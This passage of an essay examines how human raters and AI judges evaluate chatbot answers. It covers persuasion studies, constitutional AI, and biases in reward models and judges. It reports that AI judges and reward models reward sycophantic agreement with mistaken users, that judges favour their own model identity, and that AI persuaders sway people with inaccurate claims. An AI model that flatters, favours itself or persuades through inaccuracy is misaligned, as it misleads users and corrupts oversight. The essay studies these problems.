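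When raters see verdicts, their majority gets about 18 pairs wrong, and 17 of these are among the 25 that the assistant got wrong. Without help, the majority would have been wrong on only about 4 of those 25. The reward model learns the errors too. On each of the 25 pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap changes from 0.85 in favour of the better answer to 0.41 in favour of the worse one.

The damage depends on what the 25 pairs have in common. If the assistant's mistakes are unrelated, the reward model may learn little from them. But if the assistant always calls correct doses too high, the reward model learns to penalise correct doses, and training then pushes the language model towards doses that are too low. A developer who measured only individual accuracy would have seen an improvement.

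Jain and colleagues' results suggest that raters who see evidence still make fairly independent errors. They collected more verdicts on the 280 difficult sentences from raters who had seen the quotations. Individual accuracy was 75.1%, and majority accuracy was 84.5%. Taking the majority verdict could not have helped so much if the quotations had led everyone to the same mistakes.

### How persuasive is a wrong critique?

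A bad critique is unlikely to mislead a rater who can spot it, so it matters how easily AI-written arguments persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI systems changed people's political attitudes by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

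The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with how much of what it said was inaccurate (r = 0.05).

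These conversations differ from a rater's job. Participants discussed their opinions instead of checking an answer, and the study measured changes in attitude, not accuracy. Nobody argued the other side, so the study is closer to consultancy than to debate, and it doesn't contradict the finding that two opposed advisers can improve human judgement. The study also provides little evidence about quotations that a rater can check.

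Relying on a lone critic with a long list of complaints looks risky. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques contain more invented flaws, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that readers may not notice which flaws are invented. A length limit may help. Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep each turn within 100 words.

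Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help developers, because they record a rater's verdict within minutes of the critique and may train a model on it long before the effect fades.

### Critiques without an answer key

Nearly all the evidence in favour of critiques and debate comes from questions with known answers. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws, and Jain and colleagues could separate the cases where the assistant was right from those where it was wrong. Neither method works for the choice between the two letters of condolence. If a critic calls the ornate letter overwrought and the rater then chooses the plain one, there is no known answer to show whether the critic misled him.

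Reading an AI-written critique may improve a rater's taste, as Hume would have hoped, or the rater may only repeat what the critique said. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studies AI suggestions in subjective labelling tasks, notes growing evidence that people anchor on such suggestions and discusses the worry that AI assistance will make human judgements more uniform. If a developer can measure only agreement among raters, this uniformity will look like success. It will also make the assistant look more accurate than it is if the developer tests the assistant against labels it helped produce.

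Showing evidence without a verdict is harder here too. A critic can quote the sentence it would flag as overwrought without comment, but the choice still directs the rater's attention to one side of the case. In a debate, another model could defend the ornate letter, though the result might depend on which model argued better.

A developer can still measure how far raters follow the critic. It could show half the raters a critique of the ornate letter and the other half an equally long critique of the plain one. If 60% of each group chose the plain letter, the choice of critique would have had little influence. If 75% chose it after reading that the ornate letter was overwrought, but only 45% after reading that the plain one was cold, the choice of critique would have moved the result by 30 percentage points. Neither group's verdict would be correct by default. A developer who used only the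 critique of the ornate letter might mistake the 75% agreement for a shared judgement about the letters.

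## Does an AI judge with written principles judge more impartially than people?

A human rater who reads a critique still decides which answer is better. A developer can instead have an AI judge decide by comparing the two answers using the principles in a constitution.

There is good reason to expect an AI judge with written principles to be fairer than people. It has no landlord disputes of its own that could make it favor the tenant who wants to post fake reviews, and it gains nothing from the user's approval. It doesn't tire after a few hundred comparisons, and it can reread its principles before each one, whereas a human rater may only half remember guidelines he read last week. These advantages correspond to disinterest, dispassion and consistency in Firth's list of traits. A capable judge also knows relevant facts, such as what antibiotics do. But it can still be partial, because people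 wrote its principles and people's verdicts helped to shape the model that applies them.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the best-known version of the method in a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*. It trains a model in two stages:

1. In the supervised stage, the model answers prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a principle from the constitution and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
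2. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices then train a reward model, as raters' verdicts do in RLHF.

The model's first answer to the antibiotics question might be that the woman should take her pills in the morning. A principle about false assumptions would then lead it to rewrite the answer, because antibiotics don't act on colds. In the 2022 work, the AI judge decided only which answer was less harmful. Human raters still judged helpfulness, so the finished model learned from both AI and human judgments.

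The original constitution was a short list of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer one, which *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour to use good judgement in new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Claude still critiques and revises its own answers by these principles during training, and that Anthropic also uses the document to generate training data and rank responses.

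Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the post that announced the document, says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. *Claude's Constitution* says that it covers only the company's general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI also publishes a specification, but few other developers have released anything comparable. Publication is an advantage over most rater guidelines because outsiders can read the standard and object to it, though they can't tell from the text how a judge will apply it.

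### Who writes the principles and who weighs them

Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of the 2026 constitution. According to a company statement that Currier reproduces, her colleagues and several Claude models also contributed substantial parts. A judge that applies this constitution relies on a text by people with a stake in Anthropic's success, even if the judge itself has none. A developer can instead ask the public for principles, as Huang and colleagues did.

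Even a fair text leaves a lot open, because its principles conflict. A principle of kindness favours the flattering answer about antibiotics and a principle of honesty favours the correction, so the verdict depends on how much weight each one gets. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made these weights explicit. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

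reward = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₖsₖ,

where s₁ is the answer's score on the first item and β₁ is that item's weight.

Changing a few weights changed the trained models a great deal, even though the constitution stayed the same. Gaebler and colleagues gave more weight to conservative argument and less to liberal argument, or the reverse, and trained three models on the answers that scored highest. The models' political lean moved across a range about as wide as the one Gaebler and colleagues found among existing models from many developers. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers both more helpful and more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues accept that neither a constitution nor preference data can settle whose values a model should reflect.

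### How the judge reads the principles

To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues asked three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) to rank answers by the constitution. They then calculated which weights on 89 of the items best predicted each model's rankings. These weights show what a judge rewards in practice, which may differ from what it was instructed to reward.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but only one of the three judges clearly penalised it. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. A single weight in a regression with 89 related items is weak evidence, since a judge that seems to reward flattery may be rewarding something that often accompanies it. Still, the differences between the judges fit the earlier finding that AI judges can reach settled verdicts and disagree with one another.

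Once the researchers could see the weight, they could change it by penalising sycophancy and retraining the models. They then asked the models to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and a user who disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank for all three models, including on written arguments, which the researchers had left out of the training. Some difference remained, and this measure can't show whether the models had become too harsh in general, because taking a point off both ratings leaves the difference unchanged.

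The wording of a rubric can lead an AI judge to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that most people would want a chatbot to have. From 3,602 values drawn from a study of real conversations with AI, they deliberately chose 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each one, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

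For each value, the researchers wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it by favouring its opposite. They used each rubric to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps, then tested the model on about 3,300 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
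| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, with an average gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 training steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

The effect is consistent, but it is small given that the researchers searched for values that would produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. They used only one small model and warn against treating the result as an estimate of how common the problem is in deployed systems. The result still shows how a judge can reward flattery while following its rubric faithfully.

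Developers also need to know how a model responds to valid claims, which the experiment did not test. Its test messages contained invalid, contested and unverifiable claims, but none that the researchers had labelled as valid. A model trained to suppress supportiveness may have agreed less with mistaken users because it had learned to contradict everyone. If so, it would also wrongly contradict the woman whose doctor has prescribed antibiotics for a bacterial infection.

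### Does the judge favour itself?

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments to test whether language models favor themselves, even though they seem to have no self-interest to set aside. Some models don't reliably identify themselves when used through a programming interface, so the researchers could tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or that it was a competitor, and compare the results.

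In one task, GPT-4o matched each word in a list of good and bad words to either "GPT" or "Gemini". When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its matches favoured GPT. When they told it that it was Gemini, 0.2% did. When they gave it no identity, it showed no significant preference. Its preference followed the assigned identity, so a liking for the name GPT can't explain these results.

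The same bias appeared in tasks more like an AI judge's work. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another, as well as software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. They gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the models' ratings varied so little that the option linked to their assigned identity scored higher 65.6% of the time.

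Lehr and colleagues then repeated half of these experiments with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The rate was 64.9%, almost the same as before. Lord and colleagues had found a similar result with people.

Withholding information looks more promising, as it did with raters. A developer can avoid telling the judge which model it is and remove the names of the models that wrote the answers. This won't help if the judge favours a familiar style. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models preferred their own judgements even after researchers allowed for quality. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in current judges.

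### Order and length

An AI judge ought to be especially consistent, since it can apply the same instructions to every pair of answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, showed two small judges each pair in both orders. When the judges stated how likely each answer was to be better without reasoning first, Gemma-2-9B favoured the same answer both times in 73% of pairs and Qwen-2.5-7B in 50%, the rate expected by chance. Reasoning before the verdict raised these figures to 81% and 64%.

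A developer can easily correct for position bias by running every comparison in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments but needs no answer key.

Length is harder to deal with. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct solution wrong, so a reward model should choose the padded version over the wrong answer as often as it chooses the shorter one.

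An older model called DeBERTa chose the correct answer far more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced a bias against long answers.

Written criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that answers also grow longer when training uses rubrics. It cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward including something. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that reward leaving something out. A rubric for the antibiotics question might likewise give points for mentioning side effects, rest and when to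 see a doctor, but none for leaving out a paragraph the woman doesn't need.

### Biases that persist in reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts, and the reward model can add its own errors. Fein and colleagues tested whether their five reward models would still score the correct answer highest after a user suggested a different one. They used only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view, then added a message in which the user suggested an answer.

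| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 points |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model agrees with almost every user who is right, but also with more than half of those who are wrong. It distinguishes the two groups about as well as the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B does, but agrees more often with both. Most of the newer models are much better than DeBERTa, but even the best one drops its top-ranked answer in almost a quarter of the cases where the user is wrong.

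The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they scored the confident one higher. A cautious correction about antibiotics could therefore score lower than a confident wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues found that they could reduce some of these biases without retraining the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. To correct for length, the researchers averaged h over padded correct answers and subtracted the average over concise ones. They scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction p that tracks padding. They then replaced h with

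h − (p·h)p,

so that the score no longer depends on anything along that direction. Similar corrections for order and expressions of doubt also worked, though not equally well in every model. Average accuracy on a general test fell by no more than 0.8 percentage points.

The method failed for agreement with users. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models agree less with mistaken users without making them agree less with users who were right, or accepting some other drawback. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way. They also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. This preference was weak on average (a correlation of about 0.1), but for some language models the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

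### Bringing AI judges closer to human verdicts

A developer might use human verdicts to correct any biases an AI judge has. Li and colleagues trained judges to predict how people would divide over a pair of answers, because a single verdict doesn't show whether people are evenly split or nearly unanimous. In their most successful version, the judge reports a probability p that a person would prefer answer B. Its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is one human verdict, equal to 1 if it favours B and 0 if it doesn't.

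This rule gives the judge an incentive to report the true split. If a share q of people prefer B, the average reward for reporting p is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p = q. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the flattering answer about antibiotics, but only 20% would do so after learning the pharmacology. A judge that reports 70% for that answer earns an average of 0.79, while one that reports 20% earns 0.54. The training would therefore teach the judge to predict the raters' mistake.

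Training did make the judges much less sensitive to the order of the answers. In about 90% of pairs they favoured the same answer whichever came first, probably in part because the researchers had trained them on every pair in both orders. This is an improvement on any view of the standard. However, the training verdicts came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a series of invented people. Li and colleagues used real human verdicts only in a separate test, where the Gemma judge trained by this rule agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4.

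Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, take a different approach. They assume that a developer has a large set of AI verdicts and a small set of human ones. The AI judge also gives verdicts on the small set, which shows how far it departs from people, and the developer subtracts that difference:

corrected result = result from AI verdicts on the large set − (result from AI verdicts on the small set − result from human verdicts on the small set).

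For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 60% of the time and people do 50% of the time. The judge seems to overrate length by 10 points, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 pairs is 52%. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the quantities that a language model's training optimises. They also give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones, in case different models wrote the answers in the two sets.

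The precision of the correction depends mainly on the number of human verdicts. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of the 500 pairs, the 10-point estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. With only 20 pairs about medicine, the standard error for medicine alone would be about 12 points. A few hundred human verdicts may be enough to detect a general preference for length but too few to show much about a particular subject.

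Xia and colleagues define bias as any difference between an AI judge's preferences and people's, and their method corrects the judge to match people. If 10% of the judge's verdicts and 70% of raters' verdicts favour flattering answers to people with colds, the method adds 60 points to the judge's figure. This would remove the effect of the judge's medical knowledge along with its real faults. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained entirely on human verdicts. Xia and colleagues call that model an oracle, but its verdicts are no better informed than the raters'.

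Both methods bring a judge closer to whichever people supply the verdicts. If a developer used verdicts from pharmacists who had plenty of time, the same formulas would move the judge towards better-informed people. Xia and colleagues' method especially suits this because it needs only a small human sample. But the improvement would come from the choice of pharmacists, which the developer would have to make before using either method.

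### Using an AI judge to screen human verdicts

A developer could also use an AI judge to correct the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for the kinds of comparison in which people favour undeserved agreement, and reweighting the data before training. A developer could go further and have an AI grader like theirs reduce the weight of individual verdicts that seem to reward flattery.

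Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the flattering answer about antibiotics and 30 choose the correction. If the grader gives each vote for the flattering answer a weight of one quarter, the weighted count becomes 17.5 to 30. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap changes from 0.85 in favour of flattery to 0.54 in favour of the correction. A weight of one tenth would increase the latter gap to 1.46.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters correctly choose the answer that tells the woman with the throat infection how to take her prescribed pills, but the grader mistakes their choice for flattery. If each of their votes counts for one quarter, the right answer still wins 22.5 to 10, but if each counts for one tenth, it loses 9 to 10. A strong correction therefore lets the grader overrule nearly all the raters.

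Such mistakes could be common even with a good grader. If 5% of verdicts rewarded flattery, and the grader caught 92% of these but also flagged 8% of the sound ones, it would flag 46 verdicts that reward flattery and 76 sound ones out of every 1,000. More than 60% of the verdicts that lost weight would therefore be sound. Random mistakes would mostly waste data. But if the grader regularly flagged agreement with a doctor's advice as flattery, the reward model would learn to score such agreement too low.

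Gaebler and colleagues tried to limit the influence of biased verdicts without having an AI judge decide which ones to discount. They altered some verdicts in a set of comparisons between job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them on to the language models they were used to train. Rubric-based reward models passed on much less of the stereotyping, because their rubric recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured. Flattery is harder to exclude because the rubric scores it directly. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable items could never receive a positive weight, but someone had to decide in advance which items were undesirable.

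An AI judge that screens people's verdicts needs an outside check, and another AI judge may share its faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used people for this. In one check, their grader matched labels from five experts on 92.9% of 99 examples. For claims about medicine, a developer could do better by asking pharmacists to check samples of both the verdicts the grader had flagged and those it had let through. For the tenant's dispute or the letters of condolence, the developer can only ask more people for their opinions, and they may have the same biases the grader is supposed to remove.

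## Is there one corrected standpoint, and does each improvement bring an evaluator nearer to it?

Suppose a developer found people free of every bias it could test for and asked them which of two condolence letters is better. They might still disagree, and then it is unclear what standpoint correcting raters would bring them closer to. Removing one bias may also make a rater's judgments worse if that bias was offsetting another. And on some questions, it may not be a developer's place to correct raters at all.

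### Corrected evaluators may still disagree

Hume expected some disagreement even among critics free of the faults he lists as spoiling judgement, because critics also differ in temperament and in the manners and opinions of their age and country.

Hume says people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend. One reader likes a brief, forceful style and another a rich, flowing one, and one is bothered by every blemish while another forgives twenty for a single moving passage. A critic is wrong to approve of only one style and condemn the rest, but he can hardly help liking one best. One true judge could therefore prefer the plain letter and another the ornate one.

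Readers also take more pleasure in characters whose way of life resembles their own. Hume's contemporaries had to make an effort to enjoy ancient stories in which princesses carry water and kings cook their own dinner. Hume thought a learned reader could allow for such customs, but an ordinary theatre audience could not.

He did not extend this tolerance to morals. When an ancient poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem and says he cannot share the poet's sentiments and should not try. But an admirer of Homer's heroes could refuse to share Hume's sentiments just as firmly. Hume remarks that people who are confident of their moral standard won't bend it to please a writer, which explains why such disagreements last but doesn't establish who is right.

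Brandt raised a similar difficulty for Firth's theory in 1955, that two observers might have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently to the same act. Suppose one grew up on a farm that slaughtered its own animals and the other in a family that never ate meat. Both have a normal human psychology, know all the non-ethical facts about a slaughterhouse, and picture them vividly. They might still feel differently about it.

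Firth's definition refers to the reaction of any ideal observer, so if two of them disagreed about an act, the act would be neither right nor wrong. This seems acceptable for the two letters, since it only means that neither is better. People who disagree about slaughterhouses will find it harder to accept. The theory could instead make rightness relative to a kind of observer, but then it would no longer be absolutist in Firth's sense.

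### Could one mind hold all the relevant knowledge?

Full-information accounts are a related group of theories about what is good for a particular person. On these accounts, as Norlin explains in a 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the various lives she might lead. Her fully informed self acts as an "Ideal Advisor".

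Some versions require less than full information. Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt's later theory requires only the information available to people at the time, but she thinks that fairly obvious objections to this limit lead naturally to requiring full information.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the ideal-adviser approach is unworkable. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave her city job and take over her parents' farm. Her ideal adviser has to know what it is like to live each life. Neither order of living them is neutral, because the city may seem noisy and crowded after the farm, and the farm may seem lonely after the city. He could live each life without any memory of the other and recall both at the end, but the person who then compares them would be neither a farmer nor a city worker, and might care about things that matter to neither.

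Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The condolence letters show how removing them might damage that capacity. Hume wanted critics to compare many works, and he observed that inferior work pains a person who knows the best. An observer who had read every letter of condolence ever written might find "I keep thinking of his laugh" hopelessly trite. The widow has read six such letters, and that sentence may be the one she values most. If the observer can no longer feel what she feels, he has lost, through his wide reading, something he needs in order to judge the letter.

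Rosati also questions whether a fully informed self would have any authority over the person it advises. According to Beaulieu (1997), she objects that these accounts identify people with their current motives, although people can hold ideals that conflict with those motives, as when a quick-tempered man wants to become patient. Beaulieu replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives, so a fully informed self would consider them.

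The question of authority is harder to avoid when information changes someone a great deal. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that full-information theories tie a person's good to her own motivations partly so that it won't seem alien to her. But the more her idealised self differs from her, the less reassuring that tie becomes. Murphy notes that critics of Rawls's veil of ignorance have similarly doubted that the choices of imaginary people can bind real ones.

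A person's approval of a change in his own judgment also doesn't settle whether the change was an improvement. A rater who reads ornate letters all day for a year might come to love them. He may say that practice has educated his taste, and Hume would agree that it can. But he would probably say the same if the reading had only worn down his resistance. The developer could check a change in his medical beliefs against the facts, but for a change in his taste in letters it has only his word and that of people with a different history.

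These difficulties matter most for questions about how to live. A rater who knows a few facts about viruses can see that antibiotics won't cure a cold, without having lived as a farmer.

### Verdicts that every reasonable correction shares

Even if corrected evaluators disagree on some things, they may agree on many others. Hume thought that blameless differences affect how much people approve of a work but do not erase the boundary between good and bad works. So a developer can call one answer better if evaluators would prefer it under every reasonable correction, and say that the standard leaves the matter open if their preference would depend on which reasonable correction was used. This applies Firth's "any ideal observer" test to one comparison at a time.

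For example, suppose corrected evaluators agree that the flattering answer about antibiotics scores 0 for its effect on the user's health and 10 for warmth, while the correction scores 10 and 6. They disagree about how much warmth matters. If warmth has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins only if

10w > 10(1 − w) + 6w,

which requires w to be above 0.71. If all reasonable weights lie between 0.1 and 0.6, every evaluator prefers the correction, although no two of them need share the same values. Now suppose the plain letter scores 9 for restraint and 4 for richness, and the ornate letter scores 4 and 9. The ornate letter wins whenever richness gets more than half the weight, so the same spread of weights would divide the evaluators.

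The two cases call for different treatment in training. If 60% of corrected raters prefer the plain letter and the developer trains on their verdicts as usual, the reward model learns to score that letter 0.41 higher, and the training treats the other raters' blameless taste as a mistake. The developer could instead record a tie or add the user's own taste to the prompt. Once the prompt says that the widow likes plain writing, most evaluators will probably agree on the plain letter, whatever they prefer themselves. Adding the user's taste works less well for the tenant's fake reviews, because they affect the landlord too.

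Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a developer that sets the range too narrowly can create agreement by excluding everyone who disagrees. Nobody knows how much real agreement there is, because nobody has made all the corrections. A developer can look for signs of real agreement by giving different groups of raters different help, such as a pharmacist's note, a debate or more time. If all the groups move towards the same answer, one form of help is less likely to have misled them, provided that the note and the debaters did not draw on the same mistaken source.

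### When removing a bias makes a rater worse

Correcting one of a rater's faults might move him further from that shared verdict. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a similar problem in economics in 1956, in their theory of the second best. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may not improve the outcome. For example, a polluting monopoly may charge too much and so produce too little. Breaking it up would lower prices and increase production, but if nobody controls the pollution, the extra production might do more harm than good.

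A rater can have two biases that offset each other in the same way. Suppose he adds 8 points to any answer that agrees with the user, because he enjoys agreeable answers, and takes 6 points off any answer that recommends antibiotics, because he has read that doctors prescribe them too often. He judges two pairs of answers, and in each pair the answer that agrees with the user is also the one that recommends antibiotics. In the first pair, the user has a cold, and the answer that corrects her is better by 4 points. In the second, she has a bacterial throat infection, and the answer that agrees with her and tells her how to take her prescribed pills is better by 4 points.

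| Biases the rater has | Lead he gives the better answer: cold | Lead he gives the better answer: throat infection | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Distrust of antibiotics only | 10 | −2 | 1 of 2 |
| Liking for agreement only | −4 | 12 | 1 of 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 2 of 2 |

With both biases, he misjudges each lead by 2 points and still picks the right answers. A lesson that removed his liking for agreement would triple the error to 6 points and make him reject the sound advice about the throat infection. A weaker lesson that cut this bias from 8 points to 6 would make the two biases cancel exactly. If it cut the bias to 4, he would again be off by 2 points, but in the other direction.

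When two biases push in opposite directions, removing one completely reduces the error only if it is more than twice as large as the one that remains. Removing a bias is always safe when both push the same way. For biases that vary from answer to answer, what matters is how they vary together. If a and b are the two biases on a given answer, the average squared error is

average of a² + average of b² + 2 × average of ab.

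If the biases are unrelated and each averages zero, the last term is zero and removing either bias reduces the error. If they are equally large on average, removing one increases the error only when their correlation is below −0.5. So improving raters one trait at a time is fairly safe when their faults have separate causes, but riskier when one fault developed in response to another. For example, a rater who knows he is easily charmed may have learned to distrust charming answers.

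Making raters more attentive can also do harm. Suppose 70 of 100 raters would choose the flattering answer about antibiotics if they read carefully, because they share the misconception. If half of them click at random instead, only about 60 choose it. Getting everyone to read carefully would raise the number to 70, so a developer should teach the raters the pharmacology first.

In one of the simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, training went better with a rater who overestimated the agent than with one who judged it accurately.

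*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) discusses the political form of the argument. Perfectly just citizens might hide nothing from one another, but abolishing privacy protections today would not obviously make society more just. Pattison thinks older work on fair algorithms made this kind of mistake. In a just world, a person's race would be irrelevant to many decisions, so some developers removed race from their models' data. The models could still discriminate through other information, such as postcodes, and without data on race, developers found this harder to detect and correct.

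Pattison argues that RLHF largely avoids the problem, because raters only say which of two answers is better and nobody has to describe perfect justice first. This seems too optimistic about how developers improve raters. Telling raters to be impartial, or hiding company names from them, targets one trait of an ideal evaluator and leaves the others unchanged. Even a developer with no ideal in mind could make its raters worse by removing one of two opposing biases.

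Pattison also argues, more usefully here, that if we can measure the values that make an ideal attractive, we can compare the available options by those values directly and don't need the ideal. Likewise, a developer can count a rater's wrong verdicts about medicine before and after a lesson without describing an ideal observer. The count will also reveal a second-best problem, provided that it covers both users who are right and users who are wrong. The theory of the second best means that a developer can't infer from a gain in one trait that the rater's verdicts have improved overall, though it doesn't show that corrections usually fail. Without an answer key, the developer may be unable to rule out that it has removed the wrong bias.

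### When correction is the wrong aim

All this assumes that a rater's job is to find the better answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters can have three different jobs, and that developers often fail to say which one they have in mind:

- In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgments to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The designers may overrule them freely.
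- In evidence, raters help the designers find out something, either a fact about the world or what a community believes or prefers.
- In authority, raters decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

Coyne finds all three in published work. His example of extension is InstructGPT, whose researchers at OpenAI wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. His example of evidence is early research at Anthropic, where researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. His example of authority is jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups' judgments determine a model's verdict, and in what proportions.

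The role affects how a developer should choose and check raters. Coyne's framework also has consequences for correction, shown in the last column of the table.

| Role | Suitable raters | Is agreement among raters a good sign? | What correction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes | Helps if it brings raters closer to the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Helps if it makes raters more accurate |
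| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily | May make the sample unrepresentative |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not necessarily | May replace the group's decision with the developer's |

The corrected standpoint fits best when raters give evidence about facts. A developer who wants to know whether a dose is safe should prefer pharmacists and teach the other raters. But if the developer wants to know whether people find a song lyric offensive, raters who have spent a week studying the history of a word in it no longer represent listeners who haven't, even though they may judge the lyric more wisely.

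When raters have the authority to decide a question, correcting them can amount to overruling them. Suppose 100 representative adults vote 60 to 40 against a chatbot giving its own opinion on a disputed political question. The developer then drops 30 people who often disagreed with its reference verdicts, 27 of whom had voted against. The remaining vote is 37 to 33 in favour. Dropping those people might be sensible quality control on a question about doses, but here it reverses the public's decision. If the developer still says that the public decided, it is evading responsibility for its own choice. Coyne says that raters' authority depends on their independence, and that selecting them for agreement with the designers, training them on worked examples and overriding them when they differ all suppress that independence.

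Some forms of help don't undermine that independence. A citizens' assembly can hear experts from several sides and still make its own decision. Coyne thinks authority and evidence can go together. He mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, which people have reason to obey both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. A developer could therefore give all 100 adults the same balanced briefing, let them question it, and then count every vote. The briefing still gives its writers some influence, so members of the group should have a say in who prepares it.

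Coyne recommends dividing a rater's task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. He would use evidence for medical accuracy, and mainly extension for a chatbot's tone, since a company has some right to decide how its product speaks. His example for authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to decline needs democratic input. It seems better to divide this example into two questions. Raters can give evidence about who won, and a representative group can decide when a chatbot should decline to answer, but no vote should lead the chatbot to say that the loser won.

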